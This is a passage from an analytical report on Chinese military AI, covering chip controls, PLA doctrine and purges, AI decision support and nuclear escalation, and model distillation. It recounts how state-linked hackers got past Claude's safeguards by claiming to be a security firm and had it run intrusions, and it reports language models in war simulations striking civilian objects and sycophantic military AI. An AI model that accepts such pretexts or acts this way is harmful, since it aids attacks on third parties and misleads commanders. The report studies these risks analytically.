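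There is better evidence that some chips get through. Huang, the head of Nvidia, acknowledged to Congress in December 2026 that smugglers had taken some of the company's chips to China. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who heard him, said Huang had earlier called such claims a hoax, according to Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’*. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the specifics. Huang denied that Nvidia itself had broken the law, and his admission does not show whether any of the chips reached the PLA.

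Zhipu's chip supply is disputed. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, the company said it had bought no Nvidia chips subject to American controls since August 2023. Researchers at Tesari, a business intelligence company in Houston, found close dealings between Zhipu and Capital Online, a Chinese cloud company that gets most of its computing chips from Nvidia. World Journal notes that CNN could not confirm which chips Zhipu used or whether it had obtained them illegally. Both accounts could be true, because Zhipu could have rented computing power from Capital Online without buying any chips.

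A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts rented computing, covering overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, who said that losing all access to such computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. The PLA would then wait longer for the next Kimi model, but it could keep using the current one.

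### Can a Chinese company refuse?

Remler claims that a Chinese company has no legal or political room to refuse the party, though he admits that practical friction slows military adoption. If he is right, Xi could turn a developer into a military contractor whenever he wanted.

His main legal evidence is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". That plainly covers a demand for information about a company's users. It less clearly covers a request to build targeting software, which is military engineering and not intelligence work. The article also requires this cooperation to be "in accordance with law", and in another country a company's lawyers might use that phrase to challenge a request. Chinese courts answer to the party, so I doubt such a challenge would succeed, and few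 executives would risk making it.

China's AI regulations may matter more. Remler reports that they give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. The state therefore has a way to obtain models that companies have never published. A regulator's right to inspect a model doesn't give the army a right to use it, but the party controls both the regulator and the army.

Chinese companies have a mixed record of resisting the state. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. In 2020 the authorities stopped Ant's share listing, and in 2021 Ant's consumer lending service agreed to share its credit data with the central bank. Large companies could evidently stall only for a while over money. The army would presumably tolerate less delay where national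 security was involved.

Executives can also disagree in public before the party has settled a question. Tang argued for open models in July 2026, while Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to them. Companies tend to follow once the government signals its position more clearly. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. According to Ding and Anderson, recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights. Commercial caution may explain part of this, since American companies had also been restricting their most dangerous models.

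A company can avoid most military requests without defying an order, because the PLA advertises for suppliers and a company that does not want the work can choose not to bid. Remler's claim is therefore probably right about a direct order from the party leadership but too strong as a description of ordinary business. A foreign government planning for a crisis would still have to assume that the leadership could give such an order.

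### What a company's promise would cover

Even if Zhipu promised not to support military hacking and kept its word, the PLA or a criminal gang could still run GLM-5 on its own servers. The promise would cover Zhipu's staff and future products, but not the army or anyone else who has the model's files.

Companies have more control over a model before they publish it. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from a new model. But this method is unreliable. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot's model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark.

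Withholding the weights hinders foreign hackers more than it hinders the PLA, which could ask for them privately. China's proposed export ban has the same gap, because it would not restrict the country's own army. A standard that Chinese companies accepted could therefore slow the spread of dangerous models without limiting the PLA at all. Limiting the PLA would require a commitment from the party leadership, and even Xi could not recall copies that others have already downloaded.

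## AI in Chinese command decisions and the risk of nuclear escalation

Official Chinese doctrine leaves the final decision in war to a human commander, however good the software becomes. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, has printed this message for years. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that affirmed the commander's authority over AI-enabled operations. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping has been removing the kind of experienced commanders the doctrine depends on.

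Lim teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo. He began with more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used keywords to pick out about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of terms. An article counted if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person, in language such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". He did not sort the articles by hand, so his totals show how often the newspaper uses certain language, a rougher measure than a close reading.

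The 3.4-fold increase in affirmations of the commander's authority only slightly outpaced the growth in articles linking AI to command, which roughly tripled over the same years. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 in that period. Lim has shown that the doctrine persisted while enthusiasm for AI surged. He treats this as evidence of an official commitment, since nothing appears in the newspaper without permission, and he does not claim to know what officers think privately.

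The newspaper's writers mostly defend human command on practical grounds. They argue that only a person can bear responsibility for a war, and they cite the battlefield and the chain of command more than twenty times as often as party control. How well the doctrine works therefore depends on the quality of the commanders.

### The purges and the demand for software

In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the army with substantial operational experience. Xi left Liu's post vacant, which had not happened since the Cultural Revolution.

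The gaps extend well below the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, has a database of more than 100 senior officers whom Xi has purged, or may have purged, since 2022. The database covers only generals and lieutenant generals because too little public information exists about lower ranks, according to CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones.

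Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the interest in AI, because Xi hopes machines will make up for the officers he removes. This is plausible, but the motive is disputed. An article in China Leadership Monitor finds that the biographies of the purged officers fit better with a campaign against corruption, meant to prepare the army for its 2027 centenary. On that account, Xi is not trying to replace generals with AI. The article also concludes that the purges have probably set his preparations back.

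The PLA's demand for software also predates the latest purges. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had already described the PLA's attempt to use AI to make up for its lack of combat experience (FPRI, 2025), a weakness the purges probably made worse.

### False reports as training data

Lim's most original argument is that fear among officers can corrupt the data used by decision-support software. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear learns that bad news is dangerous, so he reports that his unit is ready when it is not. His report goes up the chain and into a database, where it becomes an input to software that draws on readiness, supply and personnel records. The commander then receives a recommendation that looks objective but relies on a false report. An experienced staff officer might know that a certain brigade always exaggerates, but the software would not account for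 this unless someone had designed it to check.

The problem affects some systems much more than others. Software that recognises ships in images or submarines by their sound learns mostly from sensor data, so inflated readiness reports do not affect it. Lim therefore expects the damage to be worst in the planning tools that are supposed to compensate for weak commanders. Weapons that use sensor data still depend on organisation, however. As a commentary in Small Wars Journal points out, many modern weapons can fly much further than their launchers can detect targets, so they need data links to other units.

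There is good evidence that the leadership believes officers falsify reports. The commission's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* mentioned data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Its writers also understand that AI trained on bad data performs badly. Lim found about 340 articles on the subject, including one warning that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets.

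Lim found no article among the 57,000, though, that connected the fear of punishment with the data that military AI would use. His searches turned up only discussions of civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws. This is weak evidence that the army has missed the problem, because no editor could publish a claim that Xi's purges make officers lie. Lim accepts this, but replies that the army cannot use its own press to correct a problem it cannot discuss there.

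That is true of the press, but engineers may not need a public debate. They could compare a unit's claimed training hours with its fuel and ammunition use without mentioning the purges, and AI might make such checks easier. Lim has identified a likely weakness but not shown how much harm it does, because there is no evidence of a PLA system giving bad advice as a result of false reports from officers.

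### Doctrine, military scholars and purchases

Two articles in the August 2026 issue of *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, show how far military scholars want to take AI. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote one of them, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Ukrainian by InternetUA. The university specialises in communications and the command of ground forces. Zhu wants the army to gather enormous amounts of battlefield data and display the situation as it develops. Algorithms would then produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions in real time.

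The other article, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, is more cautious. They want people and machines to make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans. This is close to the newspaper's position. Zhu's proposal seems to go further. Bloomberg's account doesn't make clear which decisions he would automate, and letting software choose which interceptor to fire at an incoming missile is very different from letting it decide when to start shooting.

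Doctrine, scholarship and the purchase requests all call for AI to sort information and propose actions faster than a staff can, but they differ on how much a person must still do. Lim probably goes too far in seeing a direct conflict between the newspaper's insistence on human command and purchases meant to compensate for poor officers. A system that proposes a plan and waits for approval satisfies the doctrine, even if the commander approves every plan. The more practical worry is that the doctrine would let a commander have the final say in name only.

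Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology built a "digital chief of staff" for a battalion by combining a language model with a live map of the battlefield. They tested it in a simulated amphibious landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, which relies on a South China Morning Post story, reports that the command team completed its cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting 43 per cent faster. The system also recalled vital data with over 90 per cent accuracy when jamming disrupted communications.

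The system's main task was to identify what the commander did not know. When an enemy armoured battalion moved in the simulation, the system flagged that it had no information about the enemy's reserves, which might have been waiting in ambush. Digi24 reports that it recommended sending reconnaissance units, while La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that it assigned them. The two accounts therefore differ on whether a person or the software made the scouting decision.

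The developers tested their own product in a simulation, against very few people. They admit that it depends heavily on past data and performs poorly in unprecedented situations. It also has a "cold start" problem: it works poorly for new commanders with no record of earlier decisions. An army that has just replaced many of its commanders would often have this problem, and the new commanders, who most need the software, may find it least useful.

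### From bad data to a misread strike

Suppose Chinese ships are blockading Taiwan and American ships are close by. An enemy has planted false radio signals, and Chinese units have exaggerated their own readiness. A decision-support system combines this false information and reports with high confidence that the Americans are about to attack, and that China would win a short exchange if it struck within ten minutes. A newly promoted commander accepts the report. China disables an American satellite to blind the fleet, but the satellite also helps warn Washington of nuclear attack, and the Americans mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear war.

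Each step of this story has different support:

- **The data.** There is evidence that units fabricate results, and deception is normal in war. Whether planted or fabricated data has ever misled a PLA decision-support system is conjecture.
- **The confident assessment.** *PLA Daily* itself is worried about this. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that in June 2026 it warned of AI models that alter facts to suit a user's biases and endorse even blatant errors. How often PLA systems do so is unknown.
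- **The short decision time.** Chinese developers and scholars openly want faster decisions. But if software finishes the analysis early, a commander could spend the time saved on checking it. That he would act at once instead is an assumption.
- **The inexperienced commander.** The vacancies and interim appointments are well documented, but their effect in a crisis is not. An officer who fears for his career may well refer everything upwards instead of approving a risky strike.
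- **The misread strike.** Some American systems do serve both conventional and nuclear forces. How Washington would react to losing one is conjecture.

An attack on an American satellite would presumably need Xi's approval, so a rash junior officer could not order one alone. But Lim calls Xi a military amateur, and operational authority increasingly runs through him and his personal staff. Fewer experienced generals now remain to tell him when an assessment looks wrong.

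A chain of five doubtful steps can seem more likely than it is because each step sounds reasonable. If each had a one-in-five chance and they were independent, all five would occur in about one in 3,000 such crises. Those numbers are only an illustration, and the steps are not independent. The same purge can encourage false reports and put a novice in charge, so the combination is more likely than multiplying the separate chances would suggest.

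### Nuclear warning and shared systems

There is very little public evidence about AI in China's nuclear forces. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reviews Chinese writing on the subject and concludes that information about actual use is hard to find. An earlier review, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), translates long passages from Chinese experts, including some at PLA institutes. The two reviews share an author and some of the same sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

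The Chinese writers discuss three main uses for AI in nuclear forces: analysing intelligence to detect an attack sooner, improving the command system, and giving missile launchers more autonomy. According to one source that Su and Yuan quote, autonomous launchers are technically achievable, and the obstacles are reliability, law, public morality and the military's lack of trust. This is a judgment about feasibility, not a plan. Some of this writing also follows Western work, including a passage by two PLA analysts that draws on a 2019 article by the scholar James Johnson, so it is poor evidence of what the PLA is building.

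AI mistakes could do the most damage in early warning. Some of the Chinese authors fear that people would find it hard to stop a false alarm from an automated system. Others warn that an enemy might contaminate the training data so that the software misidentifies what sensors detect, and that its warnings are hard to verify in the real world. No country has ever had to detect a real nuclear missile attack, so the software would have to learn from simulations and test launches.

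Even a system that checks for an attack every minute and is wrong only once in a million checks would raise a false alarm about every two years, since a year has about 526,000 minutes. A false alarm does no harm if officers have time to look for a second source. It is much more dangerous under a policy of launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's missiles land.

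Such a policy becomes more tempting when conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. Yuan describes three kinds: both types of weapon may be kept at the same site, one missile may be able to carry either type of warhead, or both forces may use the same command network. An attack meant to weaken a country's conventional forces could then look like an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces, and its leaders might feel they must use their missiles or lose them.

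Both countries face this danger. Yuan writes that Chinese thinking about a war over Taiwan includes the benefits and risks of striking first at American space systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. China also fears for its own arsenal, which is growing but still smaller than America's. Yuan's sources share Qi's worry that better reconnaissance could expose the weaker side's missiles, and add that better American missile defences could stop any that survived. According to one passage in Su and Yuan, AI could push leaders towards launching early even if it only made retaliation less credible, rather than impossible.

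Chinese experts do not all share this pessimism. Yuan finds some consensus that nuclear-armed states show no clear sign of wanting to apply AI to the weapons themselves. He also finds general confidence that deterrence will hold. Current uses of AI are tentative, and states protect their missiles by hardening them, hiding them and keeping spares. His sources also have little trust in AI and want people at the centre of nuclear command.

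China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control. A 2021 position paper used similar language, but Su and Yuan note that it did not explicitly mention nuclear command. Xi and Biden's 2024 statement explicitly calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these texts rules out AI in the early-warning systems that would inform that decision.

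### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't observe the PLA's decision-support systems in a crisis, so some test commercial language models in simulated crises. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall ran 90 simulations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. The models played nations in conflicts set in three regions. Each chose military actions from a catalogue over several turns, and a separate model described the consequences.

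Drinkall measured how often the models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and scored each choice for the harm it would do to civilians. All three models broke the rule, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

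The differences between models are probably the most useful result. Two armies could give the same instructions to two commercial models and receive noticeably different advice about whom to bomb. A commander who had used only one model might not realise that the choice of model had affected the advice.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about nuclear war. It measured harm to civilians, and a model that bombs a power station would not necessarily recommend a nuclear strike. Drinkall tested models as their developers sell them and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The models are now old, and none was Chinese, whereas the PLA's requests mention DeepSeek and Qwen, which could behave better or worse.

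The simulations also had the model act for a whole country, whereas a decision-support system would normally advise people who have other information, can reject its proposals, and know that real lives depend on the answer. A fixed catalogue of actions may steer a model towards violence if it offers many ways to attack and few ways to wait. But a tired staff with ten minutes to decide might simply accept the first option on the screen, and then the model's tendencies would matter a good deal. Measuring how much the software influences decisions would require experiments with actual officers, some working with it and some without it.

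The Chinese landing exercise included officers, but it measured speed and recall. A test of escalation would need cases in which the right answer was to do nothing, and neither Digi24 nor La República describes any.

### Could AI make a crisis safer?

AI should be compared with a human staff, since people have misread warnings and panicked on their own. Some of the Chinese experts in Su and Yuan's review argue that AI could give leaders a better picture of events and make them less afraid of being caught off guard. It might also protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack and help them repair themselves. Leaders would then have less reason to launch early for fear that later orders would not get through.

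The "digital chief of staff" offers some support for this view. It detected that the commander lacked information about the location of the enemy's reserves and suggested looking for them. A system that similarly pointed out in a nuclear crisis that only one sensor had reported a launch could prevent a catastrophe. But the PLA would have to build it for that purpose and reward officers who waited for the missing information.

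Human control lowers the risk only if the officer in charge can realistically reject the software's recommendation. That requires enough time, information from a source other than the software, and confidence that disagreeing will not end the officer's career. Officers in an army that has just removed so many generals have a strong reason to follow the software, because they can blame it for a bad decision only if they did what it recommended.

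Much of this also applies to the United States. Bresnick noted that several obstacles Chinese experts describe, including the difficulty of making AI trustworthy, resemble those facing the American military. American forces have already used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project from March 2025 that uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in automated war games. The project has built-in human oversight, and its first users were to include the Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war over Taiwan.

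Lim's argument about frightened subordinates applies much less to American officers, because they have not been through purges on the Chinese scale. But they too want to decide faster than their opponent. If each side believes that software has sped up the other's decisions, each has a reason to spend less time checking its own decisions. Yuan's sources also warn that neither side could predict what the other's AI would do.

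## Chinese hacking and distillation with American models

Chinese hackers have used an American model to break into foreign organisations, and Chinese developers have trained their own models on the answers of American ones. Most of the public evidence for both comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records of what its customers typed, and the company competes with the Chinese companies it accuses.

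### The espionage campaign of 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025 and traced it to GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they got into some of them.

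People chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. They got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted through the stolen data, while people approved the important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

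There are good reasons to doubt that this percentage means much. If a person makes ten decisions and a model carries out a thousand steps, the model has done 99 per cent of the steps, but the person may have made every choice that mattered. Hackers have also been scanning networks with automatic tools for decades. And Anthropic admits that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so some of its work was worthless. A better measure would compare how many targets the group could break into in a month with and without Claude, but nobody outside the group could make that comparison.

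The basic story is more believable than the percentage. A company that sells a model to businesses has little to gain from admitting that spies fooled it, although the story also makes the model look capable.

Anthropic's attribution does not tie GTG-1002 to the PLA. "State-sponsored" could equally mean the PLA's Cyberspace Force, the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence service), or a private contractor. The banks and chemical companies that GTG-1002 targeted are ordinary targets for economic spying, whereas Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure looks much more like preparation for a war. The campaign is therefore evidence that hackers working for the Chinese state found a frontier model useful by the autumn of 2025, but only indirect evidence about the PLA.

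Using a model that runs on Anthropic's own servers also exposed the hackers, because the company could watch the operation and end it. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

### How distillation transfers ability

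A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. To distil a stronger model, called the teacher, a developer sends it a large number of questions and saves the answers. The developer then adjusts the weaker model, the student, until it finds those answers likely. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y₁, y₂, … y_T*, training tries to reduce

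L = − Σ log p(*y_t* | *x*, *y₁ … y_{t−1}*)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student thought had a one-in-ten chance adds 2.3 to the total, and one it gave a nine-in-ten chance adds only 0.1. After enough examples the student answers new questions of the same kind in much the same way as the teacher.

Distillation is a long-established and accepted method. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team trained a small model on labels produced by a larger one. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's BERT into a model that was 40 per cent smaller and kept 97 per cent of its performance. As late as October 2024, OpenAI was encouraging customers to distil its models and giving them instructions.

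Researchers who own the teacher model can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, including those it doesn't choose. A paying customer normally sees only the chosen words, which contain much less information. This is probably one reason the campaigns involved so many questions. The worked steps behind an answer are especially valuable because they show a method the student can learn to use on other problems, while the solution to one mathematics problem is little help by itself with the next.

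Distillation gives the student's developer only part of what the teacher's developer has. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* notes that Alibaba obtained none of Claude's parameters, source code or training data. The student learns only about the subjects its developer asked about, and it copies the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. The developer also gains no chips and no experience of building a model better than the teacher. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in an April 2026 memo that the copies do not reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

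Safeguards are easily lost in distillation. If a developer collects the teacher model's useful answers and leaves out its refusals, the student model will learn the teacher's skills without learning when to refuse. Kratsios thinks some developers remove the protections deliberately. A slightly less capable copy that helps anyone who asks could pose a greater risk of catastrophe than the original.

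Chinese developers also used American models for engineering and research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to build its internal training systems and research new model designs. This differs from distillation because Alibaba could benefit from the work without training anything on Claude's answers. It may matter more in the long run, because it helps a company do research that copying can't replace.

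### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them and concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Eleven days before Anthropic's accusation, OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China.

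Anthropic later reported much larger numbers. In June, it wrote to two senators about a campaign by Alibaba, and in September it published a report covering seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | before the February disclosure | over 13 million | TechInformed |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* |
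| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | Infobae |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | Infobae |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | Infobae |
| Zhipu | June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | Infobae |

The two Alibaba figures cover some of the same weeks, so adding them together could count some exchanges twice. They also describe very different behaviour. In June, Anthropic counted about 25,000 accounts, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. In September, it counted about 3,500 accounts and a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day. If all the accounts were active at the peak, each one sent a request roughly every 100 seconds around the clock.

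The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much Claude's answers improved Qwen. An exchange might be a single question about grammar or a long programming session, and a developer may discard most of the answers. The figures do show that Alibaba wanted those answers very much.

The evidence about who was responsible also varies. The evidence against Moonshot is fairly strong, because details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the Alibaba accounts all used one fixed instruction designed to make Claude show its reasoning. That is good evidence that a single organisation ran the accounts, but Anthropic would have needed other evidence to identify it.

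Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 in ten days. A developer that does this learns what real customers ask and how a better model would answer, while the customer covers the cost. Exame reports that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from multinational companies and people linked to governments. Chinese officials using Moonshot's Kimi may therefore have unknowingly sent questions to an American company.

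### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly issued a warning about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies conclude that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

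The advisory broadens the evidence beyond one company's complaint. The agencies presumably got some of their information from Anthropic and its competitors, but they can also use secret intelligence. However, the dates in their account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 was not released until August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 until September. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but even then the period they give is wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems look like careless drafting and don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

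The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because a company may put great effort into something that gives it a modest advantage. Computing power clearly matters too, since the new American rule on rented computing could delay Moonshot's releases.

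If the agencies are right, however, American restraint looks less risky. Chinese companies can't distil unreleased models, so an American pause on releases would leave them with nothing new to copy. Officials who describe Chinese AI as mostly copied therefore can't easily argue that China would race ahead as soon as America slowed down. If the agencies are wrong and Chinese companies depend mainly on their own research, a pause would let those companies catch up faster.

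### The connection to the army

Anthropic warned in February that Chinese developers could pass copied abilities on to military and intelligence systems. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that the agencies similarly warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities.

The most likely route is through published models, since the PLA could download a version of Qwen that Alibaba had trained on Claude's answers. There is some evidence for each step, but the PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia chips wanted its Alibaba model in May 2025, a year before the campaign that Anthropic measured. That campaign could only have helped later versions, such as Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, for which Anthropic thinks Alibaba used the data.

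*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the American government has designated Alibaba a "Chinese military company", a label Alibaba rejects. The designation shows the government's view of Alibaba's connections, but it is not evidence that Alibaba distilled Claude for the army. Alibaba sells cloud computing and competes with DeepSeek, so it had an obvious commercial reason to distill Claude.

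The Chinese government's role is also uncertain. Anthropic's June letter accused it of complicity, according to Kundu, but the agencies claimed only that it probably knew. A government can know that its companies are breaking a foreign competitor's rules and not mind.

### The Chinese reply

In the state-run Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) answers Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba by quoting an expert, Tian Feng. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation to compress models, and that Anthropic's complaint was an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese technology. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper before publication.

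Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies that Anthropic accused three months later, but he is right that distillation is common. Fortune (2026) also questioned where standard industry practice ends, and American developers trained their models on vast amounts of writing whose authors never agreed to it. But these points don't answer the accusation about false accounts. OpenAI invited customers to distil its models under its own terms, while Anthropic says that the Chinese companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

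The accusation also confirms what many Chinese officials already believe about American motives. Kratsios released his memo shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, and according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), it could complicate the trip. An American proposal for common limits on AI would have come from a government that was also accusing China's leading developers of theft.

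### Countermeasures and their cost

Companies can try to identify the accounts, reveal less in their models' answers, or give suspected copiers worse answers, and the agencies recommend all three. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes advice to check customers' identities more strictly, watch for individual subscriptions with as much usage as a whole company, and quietly move suspects to less capable models.

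Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show their models' full reasoning. Techzine reports that when Anthropic's Fable 5 detects an attempt at distillation, it conceals how it reached an answer and is deliberately unhelpful. Anthropic at first kept these safeguards secret but made them visible after developers protested.

Some evidence suggests that these countermeasures work. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences harder to get through and switched to the older Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's September report. But the three agencies concluded that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Both claims could be true, since Anthropic may have guarded the cyber abilities more closely than the rest. Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, reports that copiers replaced banned accounts within hours. The countermeasures seem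 to make copying harder without stopping it.

Countermeasures against copying also affect honest customers. Suppose a company has ten million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the copiers while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 4,750 copiers and nearly 10,000 honest customers. Customers who are wrongly banned can complain, but those who are secretly given worse answers may never find out, and some of them could be writing medical software. Hiding a model's reasoning also harms safety, because outside researchers can't study it for signs that the model is planning something its developer did not intend.

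In June, two days after Anthropic's letter, the Commerce Department put strict restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, fearing that China and other blacklisted countries could use them against American interests. Kundu reports that Anthropic responded by switching off public access to both models worldwide while it asked the government for clarification. Fear of China is usually an argument for developing AI faster, but here it took two of the most capable American models off the market, at least temporarily. The restrictions limited who could use these models but did not slow the training of new ones.

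### Joint defence among American companies

No American company on its own can see a whole distillation campaign. An operator that spreads its requests over four providers may look like an ordinary customer to each, and only their combined records would reveal the pattern. The agencies therefore urge model developers, cloud platforms and the resellers between them to compare what they observe.

American AI developers already share some intelligence. Anthropic gave its findings on GTG-1002 to industry partners and the government, and three leading American developers described distillation campaigns publicly or to Congress in February 2026. The advisory covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the government can evidently combine information about competing companies. In April the White House was considering whether to share its own intelligence with the companies, according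 to RTTNews. But in September the agencies were still telling the industry to "establish" the exchange of intelligence between organisations, which suggests that sharing was patchy.

The most useful things to share are signs of a common operator, such as linked accounts, networks and repeated instructions. Customers' conversations are much harder to share. The exchanges that Anthropic examined contained private information from people who did not know that Claude was answering them, and a company that passed such records to a competitor would expose that information to more people. The records could also show the competitor which customers are valuable and what they use the model for. Detection methods become less useful once many people know them, so each company has a reason to keep its best ones to itself. Resellers have the least reason to help, since they earn money from the traffic.

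Competition law may also limit how far companies can cooperate. They can probably warn each other about fraud without much legal risk, but competitors that jointly decide which customers to refuse take a greater risk, and an agreement about how fast to develop products would be riskier still.

Rivalry with China has therefore helped American AI companies cooperate to stop others from copying their models, which protects each company's sales. In a joint slowdown, each company would worry about losing sales to competitors that didn't slow down.

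## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts because it would not drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. The dispute shows what can happen when one AI company tries to restrict a military customer that has other suppliers.

### From contract to ultimatum

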